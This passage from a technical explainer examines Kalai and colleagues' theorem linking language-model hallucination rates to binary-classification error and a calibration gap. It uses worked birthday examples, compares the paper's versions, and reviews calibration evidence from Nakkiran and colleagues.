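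For the birthday model, C is 365 once we remove "I don't know", and err_iiv(t) is 0.10 for every threshold below 1. The bound is 2 × 364/365 × 0.10 = 0.1995, which equals the true error rate. The main theorem needs δ because it counts abstentions as valid, so a model can avoid errors by abstaining even if it can't recognise any correct date.

### What the proof uses

The main proof requires the model's probabilities to add up to one for each prompt, the sets of responses to be finite, and the training distribution to contain no errors. It makes no assumptions about words, tokens, layers or a loss function, so it holds for any architecture, including models that don't work word by word.

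Kalai and colleagues note that the analysis also covers models that reason at length before answering and models that search for documents. For a reasoning model, p̂(r | c) is the total probability of all chains of reasoning that end in the response r. The inequality holds even if that total is impractical to compute.

The proof doesn't require the model to have learned from p. It works for any error-free distribution p and for models that have had further training. Pretraining matters because it gives a reason to expect a small δ. The inequality still holds for a chatbot after post-training, but δ may be large enough to make the bound trivial.

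### Nonsense and long answers

Kalai and colleagues use N for the third group of texts from the previous section, the nonsense that never appears on the test. The generation error rate becomes p̂(N∪E), which counts nonsense along with errors. The proof is almost unchanged. Nonsense above the threshold adds to the generation error rate and has no effect on err_iiv. Below the threshold, any probability not assigned to valid texts must be assigned to errors or nonsense, and both now count toward the generation error rate. The size ratio still uses only the number of texts in E.

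As with the misspelt dates, the texts in N need not be gibberish. In the June example, we can put all the dates outside June into N, which leaves 29 errors per prompt and a threshold of 1/29. The model gives each June date a probability of 1/30 for an unknown person, so the classifier now rejects them all, and err_iiv rises from 0.008 to 0.10. The bound becomes 0.20 − 2/29 = 0.131, up from 0.010 with the original error set. The true error rate is 0.193 in both cases because the model hasn't changed.

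The choice of error set matters even more for open-ended requests, such as "Write a biography of this person". Because one falsehood makes the whole response an error, a page with forty true statements and one wrong date counts the same as a page that is entirely false. Kalai and colleagues accept that it would be natural to consider degrees of hallucination. Under the strict rule, error rates rise quickly with length. If a biography makes ten independent statements and each has a 95% chance of being true, about 40% of biographies count as errors.

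The lower bound, however, can fall to practically zero. Suppose that a biography consists of ten dates, each with 365 possible values, and that the model always gets nine of them right and picks the tenth uniformly at random. There are 365 to the power of 10 possible biographies, and all but one are errors, so the threshold is tiny. The classifier therefore accepts all 365 versions the model might generate, including the correct one. A random erroneous biography is almost never among them, because it usually gets the other nine dates wrong too. The IIV misclassification rate is therefore practically zero, even though 364 out of 365 generated biographies contain a false date.

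We can again fix this with the third group, N. If N includes every biography that is wrong about any of the nine known dates, only 364 errors remain. The threshold returns to 1/364, and the bound becomes 1 − 1/364, almost exactly the true rate. But we can only divide the biographies this way if we know which nine dates the model has learned. For real biographies, which vary in content and length, it would be much harder to find an error set that gives a useful bound.

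### What changed in *Nature*

The inequality and its proof are the same in substance in the *Nature* article. Corollary 1 is now Theorem 1, and the version with prompts is Theorem 2. Kalai and colleagues prove it in the Methods section, and the supplement contains only the proofs about arbitrary facts and multiple choice. The set of accepted texts is now called T instead of A. The premise that training text is error-free is now written p(E) = 0 instead of p(V) = 1. These are equivalent when every text is in V or E, but not when there is a third group, so the extension to nonsense still assumes p(V) = 1.

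The Methods section also corrects the 2025 paper's formula for cross-entropy with prompts, which left out the factor p(r | c). This factor weights each response by how often it occurs in the training distribution. The omission does not affect the proof of the inequality, because the formula belongs to the separate argument that δ should be small.

Other changes are in the presentation. The 2025 paper had a passage headed "Not merely autocomplete", which stressed that the analysis applies to density estimation in general. The *Nature* version instead describes the result as being about "next-word pretraining". The two descriptions are equivalent, so the mathematics is no narrower. The new version also omits the remark that the constant 2 is "relatively tight". It drops the paragraph on open-ended generation too, though it still defines a hallucination as a text with one or more falsehoods.

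The most significant rewording limits a claim about difficulty. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues wrote that their analysis shows that generating valid outputs is harder than classifying them. In *Nature*, they make this claim only "for calibrated LLMs". The qualification matches the proof, since a model that always abstains generates only valid outputs but classifies outputs no better than chance.

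## What the factor of two means and when the bound says anything

Because err_iiv is the average of the missed-valid rate and the accepted-error rate, twice err_iiv is their sum, and we can rewrite the inequality as

err ≥ missed-valid rate + accepted-error rate − size ratio − δ.

The factor of two has disappeared, and each rate now corresponds to one half of the proof. The model generates errors above the threshold at a rate of at least the accepted-error rate, and errors below it at a rate of at least the missed-valid rate minus the two corrections. For the birthday model, these add up to a bound of 0.20 + 0 − 0.0055 − 0 = 0.1945, as before.

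The factor of 2 therefore depends on the share of test cases that are valid. If nine tenths were valid, the misclassification rate would be 0.9 times the missed-valid rate plus 0.1 times the accepted-error rate. The birthday model would then misclassify 18% of the cases instead of 10%, and the largest constant for which the bound holds for every model would be 1/0.9, or about 1.11. This constant reaches its maximum of 2 when the split is even.

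### Two scales of error

Someone who judges statements by tossing a coin gets half of the IIV cases wrong, while someone who answers birthday questions with a random date gets 364 out of 365 wrong, or 99.7%. Doubling the IIV error rate adjusts for this difference in how often blind guessing fails.

The birthday model has an err_iiv of 0.10, a fifth of the coin-tosser's rate. Its generation error rate is 0.1995, a fifth of the random guesser's rate. Relative to blind guessing, the model does equally well at both tasks, so the factor of two is not evidence that generating is twice as hard as judging validity.

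The conversion factor is smaller when there are fewer possible answers. If a question has C possible answers and only one is right, a random answer is wrong with probability 1 − 1/C. Dividing this by one half gives a factor of 2(1 − 1/C).

| Question | Possible answers | Blind judging, error rate | Blind answering, error rate | Conversion factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True or false | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
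| Four-option test | 4 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Day of the week | 7 | 0.5 | 0.857 | 1.71 |
| Birthday | 365 | 0.5 | 0.997 | 1.99 |

The main theorem always uses a factor of 2 and corrects for the difference with the size ratio, so it gives a weak bound for questions with few possible answers.

### Could the constant be larger?

Kalai and colleagues call the constant "relatively tight" because err_iiv can be close to one half when a concept is unlearnable, while no error rate can exceed one. A model with no information about anyone's birthday might give every date a probability of 1/365. Its classifier then rejects every date, so err_iiv is 0.5, and its generation error rate is 0.9973. A constant of 2.01 would imply an error rate of at least 1.005 − 0.0055 = 0.9995, which is higher than the actual rate. With more possible answers, the constant could exceed 2 by even less.

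This argument covers only the extreme case, but the constant is just as tight for models that know some of the birthdays. If a share u of the prompts ask about unknown people, the bound is u − 2/364 and the true error rate is u × 364/365. For any u, the two differ by at most about half a percentage point.

The constant is tight in the sense that no larger one would hold for every model, but the bound can still be far below a particular model's error rate. For a model whose only information was that everyone was born in June, the bound was 0.010 and the true error rate was 0.193.

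Kalai and colleagues also use the inequality to put an upper bound on err_iiv. An error rate cannot exceed one, so err_iiv cannot be much above one half when the corrections are small. The proof gives a slightly sharper limit, err_iiv ≤ (1 + δ)/2, so only a miscalibrated model's classifier can do worse than a coin toss. For example, a model might spread its probability evenly over 363 of the 364 wrong dates for every person. Its classifier accepts all 363 and rejects the true date, so it gets 99.9% of the test cases wrong. Here δ is 1, because the classifier accepts all of the model's output and none of the training text.

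### When the bound is empty

Since 2 × err_iiv − δ never exceeds one, the theorem is uninformative when the size ratio is one or more, because the bound is then zero or negative for every model.

A single true-or-false question has one right answer and one wrong one, so its size ratio is 1 when abstaining is not an option. With the threshold at 1, the classifier rejects both answers, so err_iiv is one half, δ is zero and the bound is 1 − 1 − 0 = 0. If "I don't know" also counts as valid, the size ratio is 2 and the bound is −1.

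Adding one true-or-false question to the birthday questions has the same effect, even if only one prompt in a billion is that question. The smallest |E_c| becomes 1, the largest |V_c| is still 2, and the bound is −1 for every model.

Less extreme additions also weaken the bound. With an err_iiv of 0.10 and two valid responses per prompt, the bound is positive only if every prompt has more than ten wrong answers. Adding a rarely asked question about the month of someone's birth, which has 11 wrong answers, lowers the bound from 0.1945 to 0.018. Adding a rarely asked question about the day of the week, which has six, makes it negative.

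Prompts with many valid responses cause the opposite problem. Suppose someone asks for a prime number between 1 and 3,000. The valid responses are the 430 primes and "I don't know", and there are 2,570 wrong answers. Errors outnumber valid responses for this prompt, as they do for the birthdays. But the theorem divides the 431 valid responses to this prompt by the 364 errors for a birthday prompt, which gives 1.18, so the bound gives no information.

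The number of acceptable ways to abstain also affects the bound. The birthday example allows only one, but there are hundreds of ways to say "I don't know." With 400 acceptable wordings, each birthday question has 401 valid responses and 364 errors, and the bound gives no information about the error rate of a model that never abstains.

The last problem is easy to fix if we can inspect the model. The proof uses the size ratio only as an upper limit on p̂(B∩V), the probability that the model gives to valid responses below the threshold, so we can subtract that probability instead of the ratio. For the birthday model, that probability is about 0.0005, however many wordings there are. The bound is then 0.1995, equal to the true error rate.

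The remedy doesn't help with true-or-false questions. Every answer is then below the threshold, so p̂(B∩V) is the probability that the model gives a valid answer. The bound becomes one minus that probability, which is the error rate. The inequality then states only that the error rate is at least itself, because a classifier that rejects everything contains no information about the model.

### A threshold for each prompt

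A mixture of questions needs a different repair. Kalai and colleagues do not state it in either version of the paper, but it follows from their proof. Instead of a single threshold, give each prompt its own, and accept a response when

p̂(r | c) > 1/|E_c|.

An accepted error then comes up on the test with probability μ(c)/(2|E_c|), and the model generates it with probability greater than μ(c)/|E_c|, which is more than twice as much. Below the threshold, the valid responses to a prompt hold at most |V_c|/|E_c| of its probability, since there are at most |V_c| of them and each has at most 1/|E_c|. Averaging over prompts gives

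err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − (average of |V_c|/|E_c|) − δ,

where the average weights each prompt by how often people use it, and err_iiv and δ refer to the new classifier.

The threshold can differ from prompt to prompt, even though δ compares totals across all prompts. The step involving δ requires only that the probabilities under the model and under the training distribution each sum to one over the accepted and rejected responses together, which is true wherever we set the threshold for each prompt.

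Suppose 1% of the prompts are a true-or-false question that the model always answers correctly, and the rest are the original birthday questions. The classifier still rejects everything for the true-or-false question, so that prompt adds 0.01 × 1 to the doubled misclassification rate and 0.01 × 2 to the average size ratio. The bound is 0.99 × 0.1945 − 0.01 = 0.183, and the true error rate is 0.197. With the single threshold, the bound was −1. If the request for a prime number makes up the 1% instead, the average size ratio is only 0.007.

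We get a slightly stronger bound by leaving out the true-or-false question. Theorem 1 holds for any distribution of prompts, so we can apply it to the birthday questions alone. The error rate on the other questions is at least zero, so the overall error rate is at least 0.99 × 0.1945 = 0.193.

Both repairs change what δ measures. If each prompt has its own threshold, δ no longer compares the model with the training text at one fixed probability. If we leave prompts out, δ must be small for the remaining prompts alone. A small δ over all prompts doesn't guarantee this, because too much probability above the threshold for one kind of question can offset too little for another.

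### Questions with one right answer

For tests with one right answer per question and no abstentions, the random-threshold bound from the previous section avoids both corrections. The 2025 paper calls it Theorem 4:

err ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/C) × err_iiv(t) for some threshold t,

where C is the smallest number of possible answers to any question. The constant is the conversion factor from the table.

The same proof shows that the inequality also holds for the average of err_iiv(t) over all thresholds between 0 and 1. If every question has the same number of possible answers, the two sides of this averaged inequality are equal, because the only slack in the proof comes from questions with more than C answers.

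With C = 2 the constant is 1, and the generation error rate equals the average misclassification rate. Consider a true-or-false test on which the model gives probability 0.9 to the right answer for 80% of the questions and 0.9 to the wrong answer for the other 20%. It answers wrongly with probability 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26. With any threshold from 0.1 up to 0.9, the classifier accepts only the more probable answer, so it misclassifies 20% of the cases. With a threshold outside that range, it accepts both answers or neither, so it misclassifies half. Averaged over thresholds from 0 to 1, the misclassification rate is 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.26, the same as the generation error rate.

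The best threshold gives a bound of 0.20, whereas the main theorem gave no useful bound. The remaining 0.06 of the error rate comes from random sampling, because a model that always chose its most probable answer would be wrong on exactly 20% of the questions.

We cannot choose the threshold in Theorem 4 freely. At t = 0.05 the classifier accepts everything and err_iiv(t) is 0.50, which is well above the error rate of 0.26. Since the inequality only has to hold for some threshold, it amounts to a claim about the best one. For the same reason, it extends easily to a whole family of models. Theorem 3 replaces err_iiv(t) with opt(G), the lowest misclassification rate that any model in the family achieves at any threshold:

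err ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/C) × opt(G).

Kalai and colleagues use this to show that trigram models, which predict each word from the two before it, must make certain grammatical errors. In the *Nature* version, Theorem 3 becomes Theorem 4, and the supplement proves the stronger statement as Theorem 5.

Haupt's slides give the constant as 2 − 1/C, but it should be 2 − 2/C. The difference is small for birthdays but large for two choices, where the slides' formula gives 1.5 instead of 1. A model that assigns probability 0.5 to each answer of every true-or-false question has a misclassification rate of one half at every threshold. The incorrect constant would imply that at least 75% of its answers are wrong, when only half are.

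### Low misclassification, many errors

A large err_iiv forces a high error rate if the corrections are small, but a small err_iiv does not guarantee a low error rate.

Suppose that for every person the model gives the true birthday a probability of 0.7 and one particular wrong date 0.3. Both are above the threshold of 1/364, so for each person the classifier accepts the true date and only one of the 364 possible errors. Its misclassification rate, err_iiv, is therefore (0 + 1/364)/2, or 0.0014. All of the model's output and all of the training text are above the threshold, so δ is zero. Yet 30% of the dates that the model generates are wrong. If we change the two probabilities to 0.01 and 0.99, the classifier's labels, err_iiv and δ all stay the same, but the model is wrong 99% of the time.

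We can see what the bound leaves out by writing the proof as an exact equation. When every prompt has the same number of errors,

err = missed-valid rate + accepted-error rate + surplus + [p(A) − p̂(A)] − p̂(B∩V).

The surplus is the amount by which the model's probabilities for the accepted errors exceed the threshold, added up and averaged over prompts. In the example with 0.7 and 0.3, it is 0.3 − 1/364 = 0.297, nearly the whole error rate. The surplus can't be negative, so dropping it leaves a valid lower bound. But it can be close to 1, so err_iiv and δ give no useful upper bound.

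This model's probabilities separate true dates from false ones, so the classifier would make no mistakes if its threshold were 0.5 instead of 1/364. The model errs because it sometimes generates the date with the second-highest probability. It is also badly calibrated at 0.5, since 70% of its output has a probability above 0.5, compared with 100% of the training text. Training that corrected this mismatch would presumably remove many of the errors.

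Better calibration is not always enough, however. Suppose the model learned everyone's birthday from ambiguous records such as "4/1", which could mean 4 January or 1 April. The day comes first in 70% of the records, but nothing reveals which ones, so the model assigns probability 0.7 to the day-first date and 0.3 to the other. It is calibrated at every threshold, because the dates it assigns 0.7 are right for 70% of people. Its error rate is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. The classifier still accepts two dates per person, one of them true, so err_iiv is still 0.0014.

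The IIV test misses this confusion because a random wrong date is rarely the one the model confuses with the true date. Restricting the possible answers to these two dates gives a two-choice test, to which Theorem 4 applies. The best classifier then accepts the day-first date, which means it rejects 30% of the true dates and accepts 30% of the wrong ones, and the bound rises from below zero to 0.30. The same restriction doesn't give a positive bound for the earlier model, which ranks the true date first for everyone and so has a perfect classifier even on this harder test.

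Errors copied from training text can produce a similar pattern. If 30% of the web pages that mention a birthday give the same wrong date, a model that matches those pages will give that date a probability of 0.3. Kalai and colleagues list such errors among their causes of hallucination as "garbage in, garbage out", but don't treat them formally because they consider the parallel with classification self-evident. A classifier trained on wrongly labelled examples does learn the wrong labels. But one popular wrong date would barely affect the result of the IIV test, and the theorem doesn't cover this case anyway because it assumes error-free training text.

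### "Errors in binary classification"

In their abstract, Kalai and colleagues write that hallucinations "originate simply as errors in binary classification". Taken literally, this means that each hallucination comes from a mistake in classifying it. The birthday model is a counterexample. Every false date it generates falls just below the threshold, so the classifier correctly labels all of them errors. The classifier also rejects the true dates of the same people, and these are its mistakes. They raise the error rate only indirectly, through calibration.

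The phrase could instead be a claim about rates, that models hallucinate because they misclassify. The inequality supports this in one direction, since misclassification is enough to produce errors when the corrections are small. But the model with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 shows that errors can be common without misclassification. The next sentence of the abstract is more careful and is close to what the theorem proves. It says that hallucinations will arise in pretrained models if false statements cannot be distinguished from facts.

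The *Nature* version drops the phrase but claims that learnable patterns such as grammar and spelling "yield low error rates". A lower bound on errors cannot show that errors are low. The evidence for the claim is that language models rarely misspell words, along with an upper bound on the errors of one learner, constructed by Kalai and colleagues, that memorises the answers it has seen.

Kalai and colleagues also return to invented references, which the 2024 theorem did not explain. Few publications should occur only once in the training data, so the bound based on facts that occur only once should be low for references. They correctly note that errors can be frequent even when the bound is low, and suggest that neural networks may represent titles poorly compared with a database.

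Even if they are right, err_iiv might not show it. Suppose a question about a paper's title has a billion plausible false answers, and the model gives the true title a probability of 0.5 and divides the rest evenly among 1,000 invented titles. The classifier accepts the true title and all 1,000 invented ones, but the invented titles are only one in a million of the possible errors. Its misclassification rate is therefore one in two million, even though half of the titles the model generates do not exist.

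## Why pretraining should make the calibration gap small

The lower bound on errors is informative only when the calibration gap δ is small. So to conclude that base models err in practice, we need a reason to think that pretraining makes the gap small. Kalai and colleagues give one based on the slope of the cross-entropy.

If 90% of a model's output has a probability above the threshold 1/|E|, but only 80% of training text does, δ is 0.10. This measures a mismatch between the model's output and the training text, which is not quite what people usually mean by calibration.

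### A weak form of calibration

Calibration is usually a property of forecasts. In an example from the statistician Philip Dawid (1982), a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage. Kalai and colleagues also describe a weaker test, which compares her average forecast on the days when it exceeded some threshold with how often it rained on those days. Requiring δ to be small is like requiring her to pass this weaker test at one threshold.

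Suppose she forecasts a 60% chance of rain on ten days and an 80% chance on ten others, and it rains on eight of the 60% days and six of the 80% days. With a threshold of 50%, she passes the weaker test because her average forecast is 70% and it rains on 14 of the 20 days (70%). She fails Dawid's test because it rains on 80% of the days when she forecasts 60%.

Researchers often summarise a classifier's calibration with its expected calibration error. They group predictions by probability, find the difference in each group between the average probability and the share that came true, and average these differences. The earlier model gave every true birthday a probability of 0.7 and one wrong date 0.3. The dates it rates at 0.7 are always right and those it rates at 0.3 are always wrong, so its expected calibration error is 0.3, even though its δ is zero.

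The 2024 theorem used a stricter notion of calibration than δ. Kalai and Vempala called a model calibrated if, for every probability z, the pieces of information it generates with probability about z make up on average about a fraction z of natural text. In the 2025 theorem, δ measures the mismatch at only one threshold, so the theorem gives a useful bound for some models that don't meet the 2024 definition.

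A model can also have a small δ without any knowledge. Kalai and Vempala mention a forecaster who gives the annual average chance of rain every day and is trivially calibrated. Similarly, a uniform language model asked for a birthday gives each of the 365 dates and "I don't know" a probability of 1/366. No response exceeds the threshold of 1/364, so the share of responses above it is zero in both the model's output and the training text, and δ is zero. The model's error rate is 364/366, or 99.5%, equal to the lower bound.

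An auditor can estimate δ without knowing which texts are valid. She collects fresh text from the training distribution and a sample of the model's output, looks up the model's probability for each text, and compares the shares of the two samples with probabilities above 1/|E|. With 10,000 texts of each kind and shares near 80%, her estimate will usually be within about 0.01 of the truth. She needs to know |E|, which is easy to determine for birthdays but not for essays. The text from the training distribution should be fresh because the model that recites its training documents would look perfectly calibrated on them, although its true gap is large.

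### The slope of the loss

Take any model and multiply the probability of every text above the threshold by a number s, leaving the other probabilities alone. Then divide everything by the new total so that the probabilities add up to one again. If s is below 1, this moves probability from the texts above the threshold to those below it. The cross-entropy of the adjusted model is

L(s) = L(1) − p(A) × log s + log(s × p̂(A) + 1 − p̂(A)),

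where A is the set of texts that were above the threshold before the adjustment. The middle term is there because a share p(A) of training text has had its probability multiplied by s. The last term comes from dividing by the new total. Differentiating with respect to s gives

L′(s) = −p(A)/s + p̂(A)/(s × p̂(A) + 1 − p̂(A)),

and at s = 1, where nothing has yet changed, the slope is

L′(1) = p̂(A) − p(A).

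The slope of the loss at s = 1 has magnitude δ. If δ is not zero, a small change of s in the right direction lowers the loss. A model that no such rescaling can improve must therefore have δ = 0.

Consider a model without prompts for which p̂(A) is 0.9 and p(A) is 0.8. The slope is 0.1, so we should reduce s. The loss is lowest at s = 4/9, where the texts in A have a total probability of 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8, the same as in the training distribution. Every text in A has lost a ninth of its probability, and every other text has doubled. The adjustment lowers the cross-entropy by

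0.8 × log(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.1) = 0.044 nats per text,

where a nat is the unit of cross-entropy for natural logarithms. This expression is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Here it compares the split 0.8 to 0.2 with the split 0.9 to 0.1. A theorem known as Pinsker's inequality guarantees that it is at least 2δ², which is 0.02 in this case.

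The same argument works with prompts if we use one value of s for all of them and normalize the probabilities separately for each prompt. The slope at s = 1 is still p̂(A) − p(A), and the best possible gain is still at least 2δ².

Rescaling once may not bring δ to zero. Some of the texts that doubled in probability may have moved from just below the threshold to above it, which changes the set A and may create a new gap. We can then rescale again. Each rescaling lowers the loss by at least 2δ², and the loss has a minimum, so only a limited number of rescalings can start from a large gap. If a model's loss is one nat per text above the minimum, at most 50 rescalings can start from a gap of 0.10 or more.

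In *Nature*, Kalai and colleagues argue more briefly that δ can be expected to be small because pretraining aims for p̂ ≈ p. That is true if the model gets close enough to p, but Pinsker's inequality guarantees a gap of at most 0.10 only if the model's cross-entropy is within 0.02 nats per text of the minimum. A model that falls short by 0.01 nats per token reaches that limit in two tokens. The argument from the slope requires much less, because a model can be far from p even when no simple rescaling would improve it.

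### Can a next-word model rescale whole texts?

Kalai and colleagues limit their argument to classes of models "powerful enough to approximate such simple rescaling". The rescaling is simple to describe for whole texts, but a language model assigns probabilities one word at a time, and whether a text is above the threshold depends on all its words.

We can work out what the model would have to do. Let g be the probability, given the words so far, that the finished text will be in A. To rescale whole texts by s, the model must multiply its probability for each possible next word by

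(1 + (s − 1) × g after that word) / (1 + (s − 1) × g before it).

In the example with s = 4/9, g is 0.9 before the first word. Suppose that g would be 0.95 after one possible first word and 0.10 after another. The adjustment lowers the probability of the word with g = 0.95 by about 6% and raises that of the other by 89%. To make this adjustment, the network needs a reasonably accurate estimate of g at every word, including the first.

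Computing g is easy in the running example of birthdays. It is 1 if the model has learned the person's birthday and 0 if it hasn't, so the network only needs an internal signal that separates the two groups of people. For a thousand-word document, the network would have to estimate from the opening words how improbable the whole document is. The argument for a small δ is therefore much stronger for short factual answers than for long texts.

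Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues at Apple study a closely related adjustment in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025). They group a model's possible answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer, and consider raising or lowering the probability of the most likely answer by an amount that depends on that probability. For example, an adjustment might reduce every confidence of 70% to 60%. They prove that the model is calibrated about its most likely answer if and only if no such adjustment can lower the cross-entropy. They also prove that a small circuit can turn the original next-word probabilities into the adjusted ones, provided the circuit has the counterpart of g for the most likely answer.

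These proofs don't establish that pretraining finds every improvement that is easy for the network to learn, so Nakkiran and colleagues assume it does. From this assumption and the theorems, they predict that a base model will be calibrated on questions for which it can tell, before it generates the first word, how its answers will be distributed, even if it doesn't know which answer is right.

### Is the gain large enough?

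Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, had already studied this kind of improvement for models that predict a yes-or-no label. They asked how much a model's loss could fall if its predictions were passed through a function without abrupt jumps, such as one that turns every 0.7 into 0.6. For cross-entropy, the largest possible reduction is at least twice the square of a certain measure of calibration error and at most four times the measure itself. A model is therefore calibrated by this measure exactly when no such function can lower its loss, though its predictions may still be far from the truth.

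The lower limit has the same form as 2δ², but their theorem does not cover δ itself, because it concerns single labels and the rescaling in the argument for δ is discontinuous at the threshold. Kalai and Vempala noted in 2024 that these results used a different notion of calibration from their own.

Błasiok and colleagues also show that minimising cross-entropy does not by itself guarantee calibration. In their counterexample, a model must predict a label of 0 or 1 from a number x. When the label is 0, x is equally likely to be anywhere from −3 to 1, and when it is 1, anywhere from −1 to 3. The true probability of the label 1 is 0 when x is below −1, one half between −1 and 1, and 1 above that. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve, so its best fit gives many values of x the wrong probability, and it has no way to correct the curve afterwards. Predicting one half everywhere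 would be perfectly calibrated, but its cross-entropy is higher. The *Nature* article states without this qualification that minimising cross-entropy has been shown to lead to calibration.

Neural networks can represent such corrections with a few extra layers. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that developers of a leading model would already have added layers if doing so noticeably reduced the loss. They also conjecture that stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, finds such simple updates. They present both ideas as heuristics, but they prove a guarantee for an idealised training method that minimises the squared error plus a penalty for complexity, as long as a correction adds little to the penalty.

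Training pushes harder to reduce δ when the gap is larger. Closing the gap between 0.9 and 0.8 lowers the loss by 0.044 nats per text, but closing one between 0.81 and 0.80 lowers it by only 0.0003, which is more than a hundred times less for a gap one tenth the size. We should therefore expect training to remove large gaps and leave some small ones. A leftover gap of 0.01 hardly matters when the rest of the bound is around 0.20, as for the birthdays, but it would cancel the bound if unlearnable facts accounted for only 1% of the prompts.

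The saving per token also shrinks as the text gets longer, because 0.044 nats is the total for a whole text. For a document of 1,000 tokens, it is about 0.00004 nats per token, which is tiny compared with everything else the network could still improve.

The calibration gap can be small over all training text but large on a rare subject. If one training text in a million is about a stranger's birthday, even a large gap on those texts adds almost nothing to the average loss. Nakkiran and colleagues consider a similar problem for their own notion of calibration. They count a model as calibrated on each of several kinds of question if no adjustment lowers its loss, even one that differs between kinds. They expect this to hold when the model can easily tell the kinds apart, which should be true of birthday questions. But an adjustment that is easy to represent may still be useful too rarely for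 training to find it, and they don't estimate how rare that would be.

### What the measurements show

For years the standard evidence that pretrained models are often calibrated was a pair of plots that OpenAI published for GPT-4 in 2023. They show how often the model's answers to multiple-choice questions were right at each level of probability it assigned them, before and after reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for desirable responses. GPT-4 was well calibrated before this stage and less so afterward. Kalai and colleagues reprint the plots to support the same claim about pretrained models.

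If a model is calibrated at every level of probability, δ is zero at every threshold, so the plot for the pretrained model is stronger evidence than is needed to show that δ is small. However, the plot covers questions with only four possible responses, A to D, for which the random-threshold bound needs no calibration term. Calibration matters when the model can answer freely, which the plots do not test.

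Nakkiran and colleagues tested it in 2025. They ran more than 650 experiments on base and post-trained models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Mistral and Llama families among others. The questions were school mathematics problems, competition mathematics problems, trivia, and factual questions chosen because earlier OpenAI models found them hard. They used up to 10,000 questions from each of these four collections and drew 50 responses to each question. They grouped the responses by meaning, in many cases with the help of another language model. They took the largest group's share of the responses as the model's confidence and compared it with how often that group was right.

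When base models answered directly, in a phrase or a sentence, they were well calibrated in nearly all of these experiments. Models with a billion parameters or fewer were calibrated about as well as much larger ones, and the calibration error did not depend on how many questions a model got right. This fits the argument from the slope, which requires the model to make good use of the probability it has, whether or not it knows the answers. The one clear exception was that base models became underconfident when they reasoned step by step before answering mathematics problems. On the school problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but it made up much less than 100% of the responses.

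The theory predicts that exception. A model that works out its answer in steps usually can't tell at the start what the answer will be, so it can't adjust the probabilities of its answers in advance. To test this explanation, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small add-ons to five Qwen base models to predict the distribution of the model's final answers directly from the question. Across the five models and three styles of answering, the models were better calibrated where the add-on learned this distribution more accurately.

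Post-trained models were often poorly calibrated, and typically overconfident. The clearest comparison involved three versions of a Mistral model with seven billion parameters. The first was the base model. The second was trained further on example responses, with the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining. The third also went through direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the responses that people or other models prefer. Only the third was badly miscalibrated. The loss seems to matter more than whether the training happens during or after pretraining, as one would expect if calibration comes from cross-entropy.

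None of these experiments measured δ. They examined only the most common answer, and a model can be calibrated about that answer and still have a large δ. Suppose that for every person a model gives one date a probability of 0.5 and two others 0.25 each, that the first date is right for half the people, and that the other two are never right. The model is perfectly calibrated about its most likely date. Every date it outputs has a probability above the threshold of 1/364, but only half the true dates do, so δ is 0.5. Fifty responses per question are also too few to distinguish a probability of 1/364 from a probability half that size.

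The measurements also compared the models' answers with the truth, whereas δ compares them with the training distribution. These comparisons are the same in the theorem, which assumes error-free training text, but internet text contains errors. Nakkiran and colleagues would not be surprised if base models were miscalibrated on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. A model that had learned exactly how often people repeat a misconception could have a δ of zero and still be confidently wrong.

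So the evidence supports the general mechanism better than it supports any particular value of δ. It is reasonable to expect a small gap for short factual answers from base models, but there is much less evidence about long documents and answers reached by reasoning.

### The abstainer and the guesser

Further training can change how a model responds when asked about people whose birthdays it has not learned. In the running example, these people account for 20% of the prompts. Suppose one version of the model, the abstainer, always answers "I don't know" about them. Another, the guesser, picks one date at random for each person and always gives that date. Both still answer correctly for everyone else. The table compares them with the original model, using the same training distribution, in which every response is a true date.

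| | Original model | Abstainer | Guesser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response for an unknown person | any of 365 dates, equally likely | "I don't know" | always the same random date |
| Model output above the threshold | 0.80 | 1 | 1 |
| Training text above the threshold | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.8005 |
| Calibration gap δ | 0 | 0.20 | 0.1995 |
| Lower bound on errors | 0.1945 | below zero | below zero |
| Actual error rate | 0.1995 | 0 | 0.1995 |

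The abstainer and the guesser both have an err_iiv of 0.10 and almost the same δ, so the theorem gives no lower bound on either one's error rate. The abstainer never makes an error, but the guesser is wrong 19.9% of the time, as often as the original model. The guesser is right about one unknown person in 365, so slightly more of the training text is above its threshold.

With an err_iiv of 0.10, the inequality allows an error rate of zero only if δ is at least 0.1945, so the abstainer's gap is close to the smallest possible. The same trade-off applies to a model that abstains only some of the time. If it answers "I don't know" to half the questions about unknown people and spreads the remaining probability over the 365 dates, δ is 0.10 and the error rate is 0.0997. Under this bound, a model needs a gap to avoid errors on unlearnable facts, but a gap alone does not prevent errors. Other derivations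 set a minimum error rate without using calibration.

Pretraining discourages both of these models. Suppose the abstainer gives "I don't know" a probability of 0.99, the guesser gives its chosen date 0.99, and each spreads the last 0.01 evenly over the remaining dates. For the abstainer, the best rescaling reduces s towards zero, which removes the abstentions and leaves each date with a probability of 1/365. For the guesser, the best s also gives each date exactly 1/365. Both rescalings produce the original model. The abstainer's loss falls by 0.92 nats per question, far more than in the earlier example, and its error rate rises from 0.002 to 0.1995.

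The abstainer has a large δ because "I don't know" makes up 20% of its responses and none of the training text, not because it is overconfident. Every date it gives is right, and it says "I don't know" whenever it doesn't know, so most people would call it well calibrated. When Kalai and colleagues write in *Nature* that aligned models "should be poorly calibrated", they mean this mismatch with the pretraining text and are not recommending misplaced confidence.

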